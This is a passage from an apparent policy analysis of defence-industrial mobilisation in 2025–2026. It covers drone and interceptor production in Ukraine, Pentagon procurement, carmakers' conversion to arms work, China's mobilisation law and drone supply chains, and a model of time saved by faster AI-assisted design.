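Long-range drone makers also have room to expand. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) values the country's capacity to make long-range strike weapons at about $25 billion. At RUSI's prices, 300 drones a day would cost between $2 billion and $9 billion a year. The capacity figure is the government's own and may include missiles, but the gap again suggests that a lack of money limits production more than a lack of workshops does.

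### What Ukraine still needed from the arms industry

Ukraine still needed artillery in 2026, when its drone output was at its highest. That year its procurement agency made its most expensive purchase ever, of long-range 155mm shells. Shells arrive faster than drones, carry more explosive and are immune to jamming. In January, deputy defence minister Serhiy Boyev named extended-range artillery ammunition, air and missile defence systems and their missiles, and Ukrainian-made drones among the year's priorities (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). He asked partners to deliver air defence missiles urgently, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*.

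Civilian suppliers have taken over part of Ukraine's air defence. In December 2025 the procurement agency was delivering nearly 950 interceptor drones a day, from more than ten manufacturers, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine produces nearly 950 interceptor drones daily, prioritizes anti‑shahed UAVs for 2026* (2025). That rate is more than four interceptors for each attack drone Russia launched in March 2026. Each interceptor costs under $2,000, so Ukraine could send four after every Shahed for less than $8,000 and save its Patriots for ballistic missiles.

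Russia's faster, jet-powered drones threaten this arrangement. Ukraine is developing jet interceptors, but they are complex and their components are expensive, which makes them hard to produce in quantity. The main problem is the engines, most of which Ukraine buys abroad, РБК-Україна reported in October. Hobby suppliers sell electric motors by the million but have no comparable stock of jet engines. The government is now considering making its own for interceptors, long-range drones and cruise missiles.

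## What carmakers have been asked to make since 2025

Ukraine built its drone industry with little help from large carmakers. Since 2025, governments in the United States and Europe have approached carmakers directly, usually for parts and vehicles rather than whole weapons. Many of these approaches have led only to talks or a statement of intent. General Motors' work on the Patriot missile is the most advanced American case, with a contract and a first delivery.

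### What the Pentagon wants to buy

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have left the Pentagon short of interceptors. In August 2026 it made framework agreements to triple output of the Patriot interceptor and quadruple output of THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes (Giangreco, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*, 2026). In September the rocket motor maker L3Harris got a $4.7 billion deal to help raise Patriot output (Giangreco, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, 2026).

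The Pentagon also wants small drones in far larger numbers than American companies have ever made. Its main purchase is the two-year, $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, according to RTTNews' *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. It buys FPV drones in rounds, each following a flying competition called a Gauntlet. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last, from fewer suppliers.

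In June, 49 companies took 79 designs to Camp Grayling in Michigan for the qualifying trials for the second round of the Drone Dominance Program, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon announced the winners in September and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them.

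Deliveries have been slower. In June the Pentagon said that 30,000 drones were on their way. On August 25 its order tracker listed only 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Companies were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the competition ended, only three of the 11 had finished. Some of the delivered drones, including all 2,000 from one of those three companies, were still waiting for inspection. The whole first-round order equals about one day of Ukraine's FPV production, according to the latest estimate.

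In a separate delivery, the Pentagon sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East this year for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

Roblin thinks a shortage of parts is the most likely cause of the delay. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia depend on, and other suppliers make too few motors, batteries, sensors, chips and speed controllers. Officials knew this when they designed the programme, and hoped a rush of orders would lead suppliers to expand.

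The three companies listed as finished on the tracker had all made drones in quantity before. Neros had already completed an Army order for FPVs, Griffon was an established maker of target drones, and Ukrainian Defense Drones is the American arm of a Ukrainian mass producer. Their experience may have helped them secure parts early. If parts are the main problem, a car plant that assembled whole drones would just compete for the same motors and batteries, so carmakers and their suppliers could help more by making those parts.

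### From talks to Patriot housings

Newspapers reported in April 2026 that Pentagon officials had talked to GM and Ford about helping with weapons production. John Ferrari, the retired general, expected this approach to fail unless the military changed its requirements.

On June 16, GM's defence subsidiary and Lockheed Martin announced a memorandum of understanding that committed them to very little. Lockheed Martin (2026) said the companies would "explore opportunities" in supply chains, manufacturing and design, and extra production capacity, and would look for their first projects over the following weeks. Executives would not say how much money was involved and thought it too early to name the products that would benefit most, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed, GM announce partnership to bolster production for munitions and more*.

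The Pentagon had urged Lockheed to look for partners outside the arms industry, and a GM executive said it did some initial matchmaking. The companies then visited each other's sites and settled the legal and business terms themselves. Lockheed's chief operating officer, Frank St. John, said a THAAD interceptor and a Corvette both need precision manufacturing and a broad supply chain. But he said the aim was to share infrastructure and methods, not to blend the products.

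Stone (2026) reported in *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* that GM signed a contract on August 6 to make housings for the Patriot interceptor and delivered the first batch on August 28. Lockheed said such parts traditionally take months or years to produce, so 22 days is impressive, but counting from the contract gives the shortest measure of the project. The first delivery came 73 days after the June memorandum and more than four months after reports of talks with the Pentagon. Even four months is less than the six to ten months a car plant needs to retool for a new model.

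The comparison is a little unfair to the car plant, however, because GM had to make only one group of parts, the least demanding degree of conversion. A company can often make a first batch on general-purpose machines without clearing a production line. Lockheed did not announce a quantity or monthly rate, so the delivery shows that GM can make the housings, but not how soon it can make enough for 2,000 interceptors a year.

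Tripling a missile's output requires about three times as many of every part, so Lockheed would eventually have needed more housings. By supplying them, GM removes one possible shortage early and may free Lockheed's usual suppliers for harder work, but housings alone will not produce more interceptors.

Lockheed is relying mainly on its own factories. Its $9 billion building plan, which runs through 2030, will expand its production and warehouse space by nearly 50 percent, according to Stone. In comments to Breaking Defense, GM cited $7 billion in capital investment and $9 billion in research and development, but those sums cover its whole business, including cars, so they don't show how much it will spend on weapons.

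By November GM was discussing similar deals with L3Harris and RTX, the parent company of Raytheon, according to Faisal's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. If those talks succeed, GM will supply parts to several prime contractors, so a cut in orders for one missile would not end all the work.

### Drone motors and military trucks

In late November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was also talking to GM, Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna about supplying drone companies with motors, actuators, sensors and other components. Neither GM nor Ford would assemble complete drones (Chilton, 2026, *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*). A new military command is running the talks. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth created it this autumn to bring the services' drone programmes together.

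GM is considering making motors closer in size to a riding lawn mower's than to a car's. These would suit bigger drones but would be too large for FPV drones, whose motors fit in the palm of a hand, so they probably wouldn't relieve the shortage that delayed the first Drone Dominance orders. A carmaker could still help make small motors, but it would need different winding machines and tooling from those it uses for electric cars.

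Parts suppliers may be a better match than the carmakers. Lacks Enterprises, a Michigan car-parts maker, bought a stake in a defence contractor in April and has talked to about 30 drone makers about supplying components. Drone Dominance divided its first 22,320 drones among 11 companies, an average of about 2,000 each, far too few to justify dedicated tooling for any single design. A supplier that sold the same part to many drone makers could reach a useful volume. The 60,000 drones in the second round will need about 240,000 motors if each has four, and one factory could make a large share of them if the motor were standardised.

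In October the Army also opened its own depots, which normally repair and overhaul equipment, to making drone parts, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. The depots don't need to make a profit, so they can take small or unpredictable orders that a carmaker would refuse.

Ford prefers products closer to those it already makes. On November 24 it confirmed that it had talked to the Pentagon about military vehicles and other defence products (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*). GM already builds a light troop carrier for the Army, largely from the parts of a Chevrolet pickup. These vehicles are useful to an army, but they don't replace the missiles fired at Iran.

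Ford is more willing to enter the space business. The day before it confirmed the Pentagon talks, it agreed to buy a minority stake in Revolution Space, an American spacecraft company, and help it increase production, according to Prokerala's *Pentagon eyes automakers for drone parts*. The deal still needs regulatory approval and doesn't commit Ford to any military drone programme.

### A car battery line for drones

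The clearest American plan to convert a civilian production line concerns batteries. In September 2026 the Pentagon awarded Amprius, a Californian battery company, a grant of up to $75 million (Singsit, 2026, *Amprius wins up to $75m US DoW grant for drone battery production*). The money will help convert an American electric-vehicle battery line owned by a large South Korean manufacturer. Another $25 million will come from other sources, according to *Department of War drafts EV battery factory into military drone duty* (Borrás, 2026).

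A battery line is much easier to convert than a car assembly line, because the new product is still a battery. The building already has the power supply and dry rooms needed to make cells, and the workers know how to coat electrodes and test cells. Amprius makes cells that store more energy for their weight than ordinary ones, so it will have to change materials and settings and may have to replace some machines. This is the looser kind of conversion, in which weapon makers buy civilian parts.

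Amprius expects the line to be able to make 12 million cells a year when it is complete (Corbit, 2026, *Amprius Technologies Wins Up to $75 Million Grant for U.S. Drone Battery*). If a small FPV drone uses 12 cells, the line could power a million of them a year, and the second Drone Dominance order would take up 6 percent of its annual capacity. The grant also covers batteries for larger drones, up to about 600 kilograms, which use many more cells each, so the line could supply fewer of them.

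The Pentagon wants the line to be commercially viable, which may be difficult because military orders on the present scale would leave most of it idle unless Amprius also sold to civilian drone makers. Those customers would also help in a war, because the line would already be running and the government could redirect its output. The project has a grant but no production yet, so it is too early to tell how much time the conversion saves.

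### Europe's empty factories

Europe has been seeking weapons while its carmakers, which can build more cars than they can sell, have been looking for other work. A plant about to close already has a building, a trained workforce and local politicians eager to save it.

The French government approached Renault about drones in 2025. In January 2026 Renault confirmed that it would work with Turgis Gaillard, a small French aerospace company, on a drone for the armed forces. French press reports said that it was a long-range attack drone, that the work would take place at Renault's Le Mans and Cléon plants, and that the target was up to 600 a month. This goes further than GM's housings because Renault would help make a whole weapon and adapt its design to car-industry methods. Even at the full rate, monthly output would be about a tenth of what Russia's Yelabuga site can make.

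Volkswagen agreed with its workers in December 2024 to stop making cars at Osnabrück in 2027. About 2,300 people work at the plant. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was talking to Rafael, the Israeli maker of the Iron Dome air defence system, about using the plant. The plan was to make the trucks, launchers and generators that go with the system, while Rafael would have the missiles made elsewhere. Production could begin within 12 to 18 months if the workers agreed.

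That division of work avoids many of the problems with putting weapons in a car plant. Welding a launcher or fitting out a truck resembles what Osnabrück's workers already do, and no explosives need to enter the building. However, the plant would not increase the supply of interceptors, which is usually what air defence lacks.

Arms makers have also moved to convert civilian plants, including some they already owned. In February 2025 KNDS, a Franco-German tank maker, agreed to take over a train factory in Görlitz from Alstom, in stages, to make parts for tanks and other armoured vehicles. It planned to keep about half of the 700 workers. The same month, the German arms company Rheinmetall said it would switch two of its own car-parts plants, in Berlin and Neuss, mostly to defence work. An arms maker that owns the plant can bring its own drawings, engineers and orders, and it doesn't have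 to persuade a car company's shareholders that weapons are a good business.

Workers can also move to arms plants without their own factory being converted. In 2024 Rheinmetall agreed to offer jobs at its ammunition plant in Unterlüss to up to 100 workers from a Continental brake factory in nearby Gifhorn that was due to close. For ammunition, this works better than converting a factory because the plant is already laid out for explosives.

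| Case | Kind of conversion | Status | Time to first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Patriot housings | Parts for a prime contractor | First batch delivered August 28, 2026 | 22 days from contract, 73 from memorandum |
| GM, drone motors | Parts for drone makers | Preliminary talks, November 2026 | No agreement yet |
| Ford, military vehicles | Products close to its civilian range | Talks confirmed November 24, 2026 | No agreement yet |
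| Amprius, drone batteries | Components from a converted line | Grant reported September 2026 | No production yet |
| Renault, drones | Whole weapon, with a specialist partner | Partnership confirmed January 2026 | Target of up to 600 a month |
| Volkswagen, Osnabrück | Vehicles and launchers for a prime contractor | Talks reported March 2026 | 12 to 18 months expected |
| KNDS, Görlitz | Vehicle parts, under an arms maker's ownership | Takeover agreed February 2025 | Gradual handover planned |

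The table has only one measured time, for the easiest task, so it doesn't show whether a carmaker could produce a whole weapon quickly. It does suggest that both governments and companies expect conversion to work best for parts and vehicles, as it did in Detroit in the 1940s.

### Why carmakers hesitate

Car executives gave the Pentagon's latest proposals a mixed reception, according to Prokerala. One reason is profit margins, which Betz (2026) identifies as a hurdle in *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford*. The Drone Dominance price targets make the margin problem worse for parts suppliers, because the Pentagon wants drone prices to fall by more than half while American suppliers replace cheap Chinese components with their own.

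The orders are also small by a carmaker's standards. Drone Dominance will spend an average of $550 million a year, about 0.3 percent of GM's annual sales, and most of that will go to drone companies rather than to their suppliers. The Pentagon expects the military drone market to reach $20 billion to $30 billion a year, according to Faisal. That is roughly 36 to 55 times the programme's yearly budget. A company that tools up now is therefore betting on purchases that Congress has yet to fund and that a later government might not want.

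Peace is also a risk for carmakers. Mark Cancian's warning that missile orders could end in two years applies even more strongly to them, because they would have to find another use for the equipment. A carmaker that gave up a model to make weapons might also lose that model's customers for good. In 1941 Detroit's companies would not convert unless their rivals did, and competition gives them the same reason to hold back today. GM can avoid much of this risk by making missile parts on spare machines while its car lines keep running, but that limits how much it can contribute.

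Reputation matters more to some carmakers than to others. GM, which has a defence subsidiary, has been the most interested, whereas Ford has long kept to vehicles and similar equipment. A company that sells cars in dozens of countries may lose some buyers by making missiles. It could also lose access to a foreign market if the government there objected to the weapons or to the country that used them. Launchers and generators are easier to justify to customers and staff than warheads, though an air defence system needs all three.

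Workers at a plant with a full order book have little reason to accept retraining and security checks for a contract that might last two years. Workers at Osnabrück have more reason to accept them because they face losing their jobs, but weapons work may not employ many of them. If the housings for one interceptor took 20 hours of work (an invented figure), making them for 2,000 interceptors a year would employ only about 20 to 25 people. Making vehicles would employ far more, which is another reason unions and local politicians may prefer it.

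Other industries also want the same empty factories. Panasonic plans to convert its electric-vehicle battery plant in Kansas to serve data centres from the third quarter of 2029, about three years after the announcement, according to Bonner (2026), in *Panasonic to convert Kansas EV battery factory for data centre applications*. Once such plants have new customers, a government that wants them for weapons will have to outbid those customers or order the plants to stop supplying them.

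### Paying companies to be ready

Governments can change this calculation in several ways. The long framework agreements for missiles help carmakers only if missile makers give their suppliers similarly long contracts. A carmaker with a one-year contract for housings gains little from Lockheed's seven-year agreement with the Pentagon.

For drones, the Pentagon has relied more on competition. When Neros finished its order early, the Pentagon rewarded it with another for 2,000 drones. Such rewards encourage assemblers to compete for scarce parts, but they don't guarantee a motor factory a buyer. The ban on Chinese components does more for parts makers, since it removes their cheapest rivals from the military market. But a new American motor plant could lose its customers if Congress relaxed the ban during a shortage.

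The Amprius grant deals with the problem more directly. The Pentagon pays part of the cost of the conversion equipment in advance, so the company needs fewer orders to break even. But the government could end up paying for capacity that nobody uses.

The Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network proposed in the House of Representatives would apply the same idea to commercial manufacturers more widely. Wanek's judgement that the proposed $131 million is too small looks right, because converting a single battery line can cost up to $75 million. At that price, the money would pay for fewer than two conversions.

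The money would go further if the network paid for trial orders, like the educational orders of 1938, rather than whole production lines. GM needed a contract, drawings and access to suitable machines to make its first housings, and a similar order might cost a few million dollars. The network would have to repeat the orders to keep the companies ready, because machines get sold, staff leave and weapons change.

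## Who owns the civilian factories and parts

A country can convert only the factories it has, so conversion, if it works, favours whoever has the most civilian industry. In most of the relevant products that is China. In 2024 China built about 31 million cars, trucks and buses and the United States built 10.6 million, according to the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers. Japan, South Korea and Germany, all US allies, built another 16 million between them, leaving the four countries about 4 million short of China.

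Early in a war, idle capacity is more useful than total capacity because a government can use it without stopping civilian production. China's statistics bureau reported that the country's car industry used about 72 percent of its capacity in 2024. If that rate holds for vehicle assembly, China could have built roughly 12 million more vehicles, which is more than total American output. Europe also has idle car plants, but in both places the presses and paint shops are of little use for making missiles.

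China's lead in batteries is larger. The International Energy Agency estimated that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide in 2024, when battery plants could have made about three times as many as customers bought. Ten million FPV drones would take only about 0.2 percent of that year's battery demand, assuming each drone's battery holds 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so plants in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States could also supply enough. China also assembles most of the world's phones and laptops, which use small cameras and circuit boards similar to those in drones.

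China makes about 70 percent of the world's drones, according to estimates cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a study for RUSI, puts China's share of the market for multirotor drones and their parts at about 80 percent. The Hoover Institution reports that one Chinese company, DJI, has 76 percent of the commercial drone market. That figure may be old, since the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of drone supply chains, gives the same number for March 2021.

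These shares can't include all the drones made for the war in Ukraine. Ukraine and Russia together assembled more than eight million drones in 2025, about half of Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world. China's strength is therefore in civilian drones and in the parts that both armies buy. In mid-2025 the three leading American makers of multirotor drones could together produce about 48,000 a year, according to Tollast. Ukraine now makes that many drones in less than two days. Taiwan expected to make 10,000 tactical drones in 2025.

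### How China has prepared

China's legislature adopted a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law on August 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. The law defines mobilisation as measures to speed the move from peace to war and "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

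Under the draft published in April, a company with an assigned role in military production must store the equipment, materials, parts and software it would need to switch over or expand. It must also train a specialist team, write plans and hold drills. Once the state orders mobilisation, the company must deliver on time and its suppliers must serve it first. The state compensates direct losses, and it can fine a company that persistently fails to keep its capacity ready. The adopted law kept the draft's reserve of production capacity and its security reviews of military supply chains, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells data on Chinese firms. The original 2010 law did not require such reviews.

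The American War Department wanted much the same arrangement in the 1930s but had no authority to place the orders. Hoffman points out in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that China's draft also promotes shared technical standards for civilian and military goods. Such standards could shorten qualification, because a civilian part would need fewer changes before the army accepted it.

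Judging by the law's wording, the Institute for the Study of War thinks that the new power to "expropriate" property implies more lasting control than the old power to requisition it, and that China might use the law in a crisis short of war to direct its drone makers. The Institute is not describing anything China has done.

In November 2020 China's army held a drill in which private firms received a sudden order for large trailers, according to C4Defence's *Private Firms Begin Military Production in China* (2020). *China's Army Steps Up War Prep With Civilian Mobilization Exercise*, a reposted article that seems to describe the same drill, adds that workers took eight hours to adapt a trailer to carry a 40-ton tank, and that car production lines switched to making light combat vehicles. Vehicles were the easiest conversion for Detroit, so the drill is little evidence of how well factories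 could switch to harder products.

Private Chinese firms make military drones. Sichuan Tengden, an ostensibly private company, builds an attack drone (Defense One, 2025). In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, Hosford (2026) found other civilian suppliers advertising military features such as radar-absorbing coatings, a 100-kilometre data link and a camera module that recognises targets for an FPV drone. Hosford infers that the armed forces are the intended customer, which is likely, but a product brochure is not evidence of orders or volume.

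The closest Chinese parallel to the Pentagon's talks with carmakers is in Liangping, a district of Chongqing that wants to use the city's car and motorcycle suppliers to make drones more cheaply. "We are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production," a local official said in ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026). The stated market is civilian, and the claim that the drones have a military purpose comes from unnamed analysts.

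Chinese researchers are less confident than foreign observers. A Beijing Institute of Technology study found that the drone industry could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs, mainly because civilian firms were hard to mobilise, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the mobilisation system suffered from confusing bureaucracy, poor staffing and unreliable data on available resources. *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* (Richter and Wang, 2025) describes how, until recently, the system served mainly for emergency response and economic subsidy. The new law addresses these faults, but it has been in force for only two months.

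### Chinese parts in Ukrainian drones

Ukraine used to import whole Chinese drones but now assembles its own from parts, many of them Chinese. In 2022 it imported about 530,000 drones and made 3,000 to 5,000. By 2026 it was assembling 99 percent of its drones at home, according to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Estimates of the Chinese share measure different things.

| Period | What the estimate covers | Chinese share |
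|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imported complete drones | 97 percent |
| January to May 2024 | Value of imported drone parts | 89 percent |
| First half of 2025 | Value of imported drone parts | About 38 percent |
| January 2026 | Parts in FPV drones, one large maker's estimate | About 85 percent |

The first three figures come from customs data in the Snake Island Institute's study. The last comes from Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, who spoke to the Financial Times, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026).

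The fall to 38 percent probably overstates Ukraine's independence. Most of the other imports came from the European Union, and Chinese goods often reach Ukraine through intermediaries in Poland and other countries. The customs records also seem to miss many imports. They show only $135 million of drone parts for 2024, or about $110 for each of the 1.2 million FPV drones delivered that year. In the institute's survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, 29 still imported parts from China.

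Parts made in Ukraine can have Chinese contents too. A workshop in Kyiv may wind its own motors, but the magnets come from abroad. So do battery chemicals and many chips. Tax rules increased this reliance on imports. Ukraine exempted imported finished parts from value-added tax but charged it on magnets and other inputs, so a Chinese motor could cost less than the materials and labour for a Ukrainian one.

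### Export controls and how makers responded

China has tightened its controls in stages. In 2023 it restricted exports of larger drones and began requiring licences for engines, thermal cameras and some radios. In September 2024 it extended the restrictions to flight controllers, motors, frames and cameras. Three months later it withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio, according to Tollast.

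China's latest export rules took effect on November 18, 2026. According to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026), they cover specialised autopilots, some engines and radios, and powerful electric motors, and they require exporters to name the end user. The motor controls start at 48 volts and 3 kilowatts. Most FPV drones use smaller motors, so the rules are more likely to affect heavy bomber and long-range drones.

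Ukrainian makers bought parts through third countries, looked for suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, and made more parts themselves. One manufacturer said going through a third country added only 1 or 2 percent to the price and the delays did more harm. In the survey, 40 percent of companies reported late deliveries from China. Shortages could raise prices much more than rerouting did, and by February 2024 some parts had tripled in price.

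Russia faces the same rules on paper, but when Nordsint approached Chinese manufacturers as a Russian client with an openly military purpose, it found a network of firms willing to sell (*Gone fishing*, 2026). Russian buyers also bought a Chinese factory that made 100,000 motors a month while Yakovenko was negotiating for its whole output.

Such trade is hard for anyone to police. In *PRC Supply Chain Ecosystem Behind Iran's Drone Campaign*, Nye and Sun trace parts and machinery for Iran's drones to China's civilian industry, which they call a "manufacturing plain" of small, interchangeable firms. If sanctions close one firm, another nearby can take its orders. Beijing may also find so many small firms harder to mobilise than a few large contractors.

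Tollast found that parts made elsewhere cost more, in some cases ten times as much. The US Army's 2026 budget listed a set of six FPV drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. New suppliers are emerging slowly. Two American companies plan to make 500,000 drone batteries a year on $25 million manufacturing lines, with first deliveries in 2027, according to Shephard Media (2026).

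### The motor line at Tobyhanna

The US Army dealt with its shortage of small motors by installing a production line at Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania, which repairs radars and other electronics. The line opened on June 30, 2026, and can make more than 500,000 motors a year, according to *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives* (Weinschenk, 2026). The Army reused the depot's site and its electronics workforce, but the production equipment was new.

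The Army first planned to make a million complete drones within two or three years. Schadlow, in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win the Drone War*, objected that government drone plants would take scarce parts from private companies and cut soldiers off from commercial innovation. The revised plan addresses the first objection, because the depot now adds to the supply of parts and can make them for private drone makers. Colonel James Crocker, who helps run the programme, told Aerospace America that the Army wanted production lines it could adapt when drones change.

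Only 5 to 15 people operate the motor line. A second new line at the depot makes 90,000 to 150,000 circuit cards a year with one or two operators. The shortage is therefore of machines and materials, not workers. The Army didn't say what the work cost, so outsiders can't compare it with converting a civilian motor factory. The Army opened the motor line less than a year after the Pentagon's drone memo of July 2025, about as fast as a carmaker retools an existing plant.

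*Army-made motors power historic ‘Game of Drones’ flight* (Kaneshiro, 2026) reports that two of the first motors flew in July on a drone that stayed up for nearly nine hours, a record for its class. The flight is good evidence of the motors' quality, but it doesn't show that they can be made in large numbers. The first goal is 200,000 motors, and the Army gave Breaking Defense no date for reaching it.

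At full capacity, the Tobyhanna line could equip 125,000 four-motor drones a year. The second Drone Dominance order would take about half of its annual output. The United States would need 64 to 72 such lines to match Ukraine's eight to nine million FPV drones. Together, those lines would employ at most about 1,100 operators. One Chinese factory, which Yakovenko lost to the Russians, made more than twice as many motors as Tobyhanna can.

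### From civilian size to military advantage

A large civilian manufacturing base helps most with weapons made from civilian parts, and China doesn't rely on it for other weapons. State-owned arms conglomerates such as Norinco supply its munitions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the PRC Military Munitions System*. China builds three times as many cars as the United States, but that doesn't give it a proportional lead in rocket motors.

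Imported chips are a weakness for China's advanced weapons, but less so for its small drones. Tollast notes that flight controllers for FPV drones commonly use the STM32F405, an inexpensive processor from the European company STMicroelectronics. Chinese firms make similar chips, and China dominates production of older semiconductors. A ban on exporting the European chips to China would probably cause delays and some redesign without stopping drone production.

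China imports most of its oil, so a blockade would hurt transport and the chemical industry. It would disrupt China's factories less, because the country generates most of its electricity from domestic coal and other local sources. Only about 4 percent comes from natural gas, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

War would also change how much capacity is available. China's exporters would lose many foreign customers, which would free their plants for military work, but they could also lose foreign suppliers. Many of the plants are near the coast, within reach of missiles. Battery and magnet plants are hard to move, though small drone workshops can scatter as Ukraine's did.

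The weapons must also suit the war. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an FPV drone typically has a range of about 20 kilometres, so China could use millions of them only after landing troops. Taiwan's defenders could use theirs on the beaches from the first day. The Institute for the Study of War considers a shortage of military transport ships a major limit on a Chinese landing. China's civilian ships may therefore be more useful in an invasion than its drone factories, and many of those ships need little conversion.

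Some people think allied industry can offset China's because the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together make nearly as many vehicles as China. South Korean and Japanese companies also have experience making batteries, and Ukraine has designs proven in combat. Tollast wants to turn existing agreements, such as those between Britain and Ukraine and between Taiwan and Poland, into formal alliances whose members make parts as well as assemble drones.

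The opposing case is that these countries don't form one industry. Each government would supply its own forces first, and some might stay out of the war. Tollast expects no surplus of Ukrainian drones soon, and thinks a British- and Latvian-led coalition would struggle to supply Ukraine with a million drones without Chinese parts. Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese scholar, sees the Pentagon's talks with carmakers as a symptom of decades of offshoring, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026). Zhang was writing in a state-affiliated newspaper, but the United States does rely on foreign motors and magnets.

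The opposing case is stronger for the first year of a war, because allied car plants cannot make up for missing magnets. Over several years the allies could build more lines like Tobyhanna's if they had the materials. Stockpiles could supply magnets for part of that time. Assuming each drone needs 50 grams of magnets, ten million drones would need 500 tonnes. A government could store that much in a single warehouse, but it would have to buy the magnets while China was still willing to sell them.

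## How much time superhuman design could save

Superhuman design might help a country with fewer factories than its rival make better use of them. If design normally takes D months and AI does the work s times faster, it saves D(1 − 1/s) months. Doubling the speed saves half of D, and a tenfold speed-up saves nine-tenths, so going faster still can save at most another tenth. The total saving can't exceed D unless the AI also changes the work that follows design.

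### Three routes to full output

The months in this table are illustrative. They assume that the government has already decided to buy the weapon and that each step starts when the last one ends, although in practice the steps overlap.

| Step | New plant, existing weapon | Converted plant, existing weapon | Converted plant, redesigned weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the weapon and the production line | 6 | 6 | 12 |
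| Construction, machines and tooling | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| Qualification | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Ramp-up | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 51 | 39 | 36 |
| Total with design ten times faster | 45.6 | 33.6 | 25.2 |

An existing weapon needs only a production plan, so its design step is short. A redesigned weapon needs twice as much design work, but the plant then waits only for dies and fixtures, not special machines. The plant's workers also reach full speed sooner because the work resembles what they did before.

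At today's design speed, redesigning the weapon takes three months less than plain conversion, a difference too small to be meaningful when the inputs are guesses. Making design ten times faster saves 5.4 months on either route that keeps the existing weapon and 10.8 months on the redesign, which then takes 8.4 months less than plain conversion. Redesign gains the most because it replaces time spent waiting for machines, which faster design doesn't shorten, with design work.

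The result depends heavily on how long qualification testing takes. If the military takes 24 months to qualify the new design instead of 12, the redesigned weapon takes 37.2 months in total, longer than the 33.6 months for plain conversion. The two routes tie when qualification takes 20.4 months. At ordinary design speed they would tie at 15 months, so superhuman design allows about five more months of qualification before the redesigned weapon loses its advantage.

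### How real projects compare

Forethought estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build, and that some very ambitious projects take less than a year. If construction took 12 months instead of 24, the new plant in the table would take 39 months at ordinary design speed, the same as the converted one. Converting a factory to make an existing weapon therefore saves time only if building a new one would take more than 12 months.

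The train factory at Görlitz is an example of plain conversion. The tank maker KNDS agreed to take it over in February 2025 and delivered the first parts at the end of that year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *KNDS reports record orders and strong revenue growth*. By June 30, 2026, KNDS had converted more than half of the 70,000 square metres of production space and was making hulls and turret housings for the Leopard 2 tank, according to its *Görlitz Builds the Future* (2026). It expects to finish in 2027, Army Technology reports. The first parts took about ten months, about half the 21 that the table allows for design and machines, while the whole conversion will take at least 23. Converting Görlitz was easier than converting a car plant to make missiles would be, because KNDS brought its own proven designs and the work is mostly heavy metal structures.

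Renault's drones are the closest current example of redesigning a weapon for a carmaker to build. Six defence companies let Renault take their drones apart, according to Blick's *Renault va produire des drones-kamikazes moins chers* (2026). Renault's engineers first counted the screws and found 200 in a drone with a one-metre wingspan. Éric Esperance, a consultant who used to work for the parts maker Valeo, said that a screw takes four seconds to fit and a clip half a second, and that two screws and three clips can replace 14 screws. By those figures, the job would take 9.5 seconds instead of 56.

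Other changes gave up some performance. For Chorus, a long-range drone, the designers made the wings and fuselage smaller and simpler so that robots could weld them. They also chose a €15,000 combustion engine over a jet engine costing €700,000 to €800,000, so the drone will fly as far but more slowly. For Toutatis, a short-range drone, Renault persuaded the arms company Thales to accept plastic instead of carbon fibre because the drone flies for only a few minutes.

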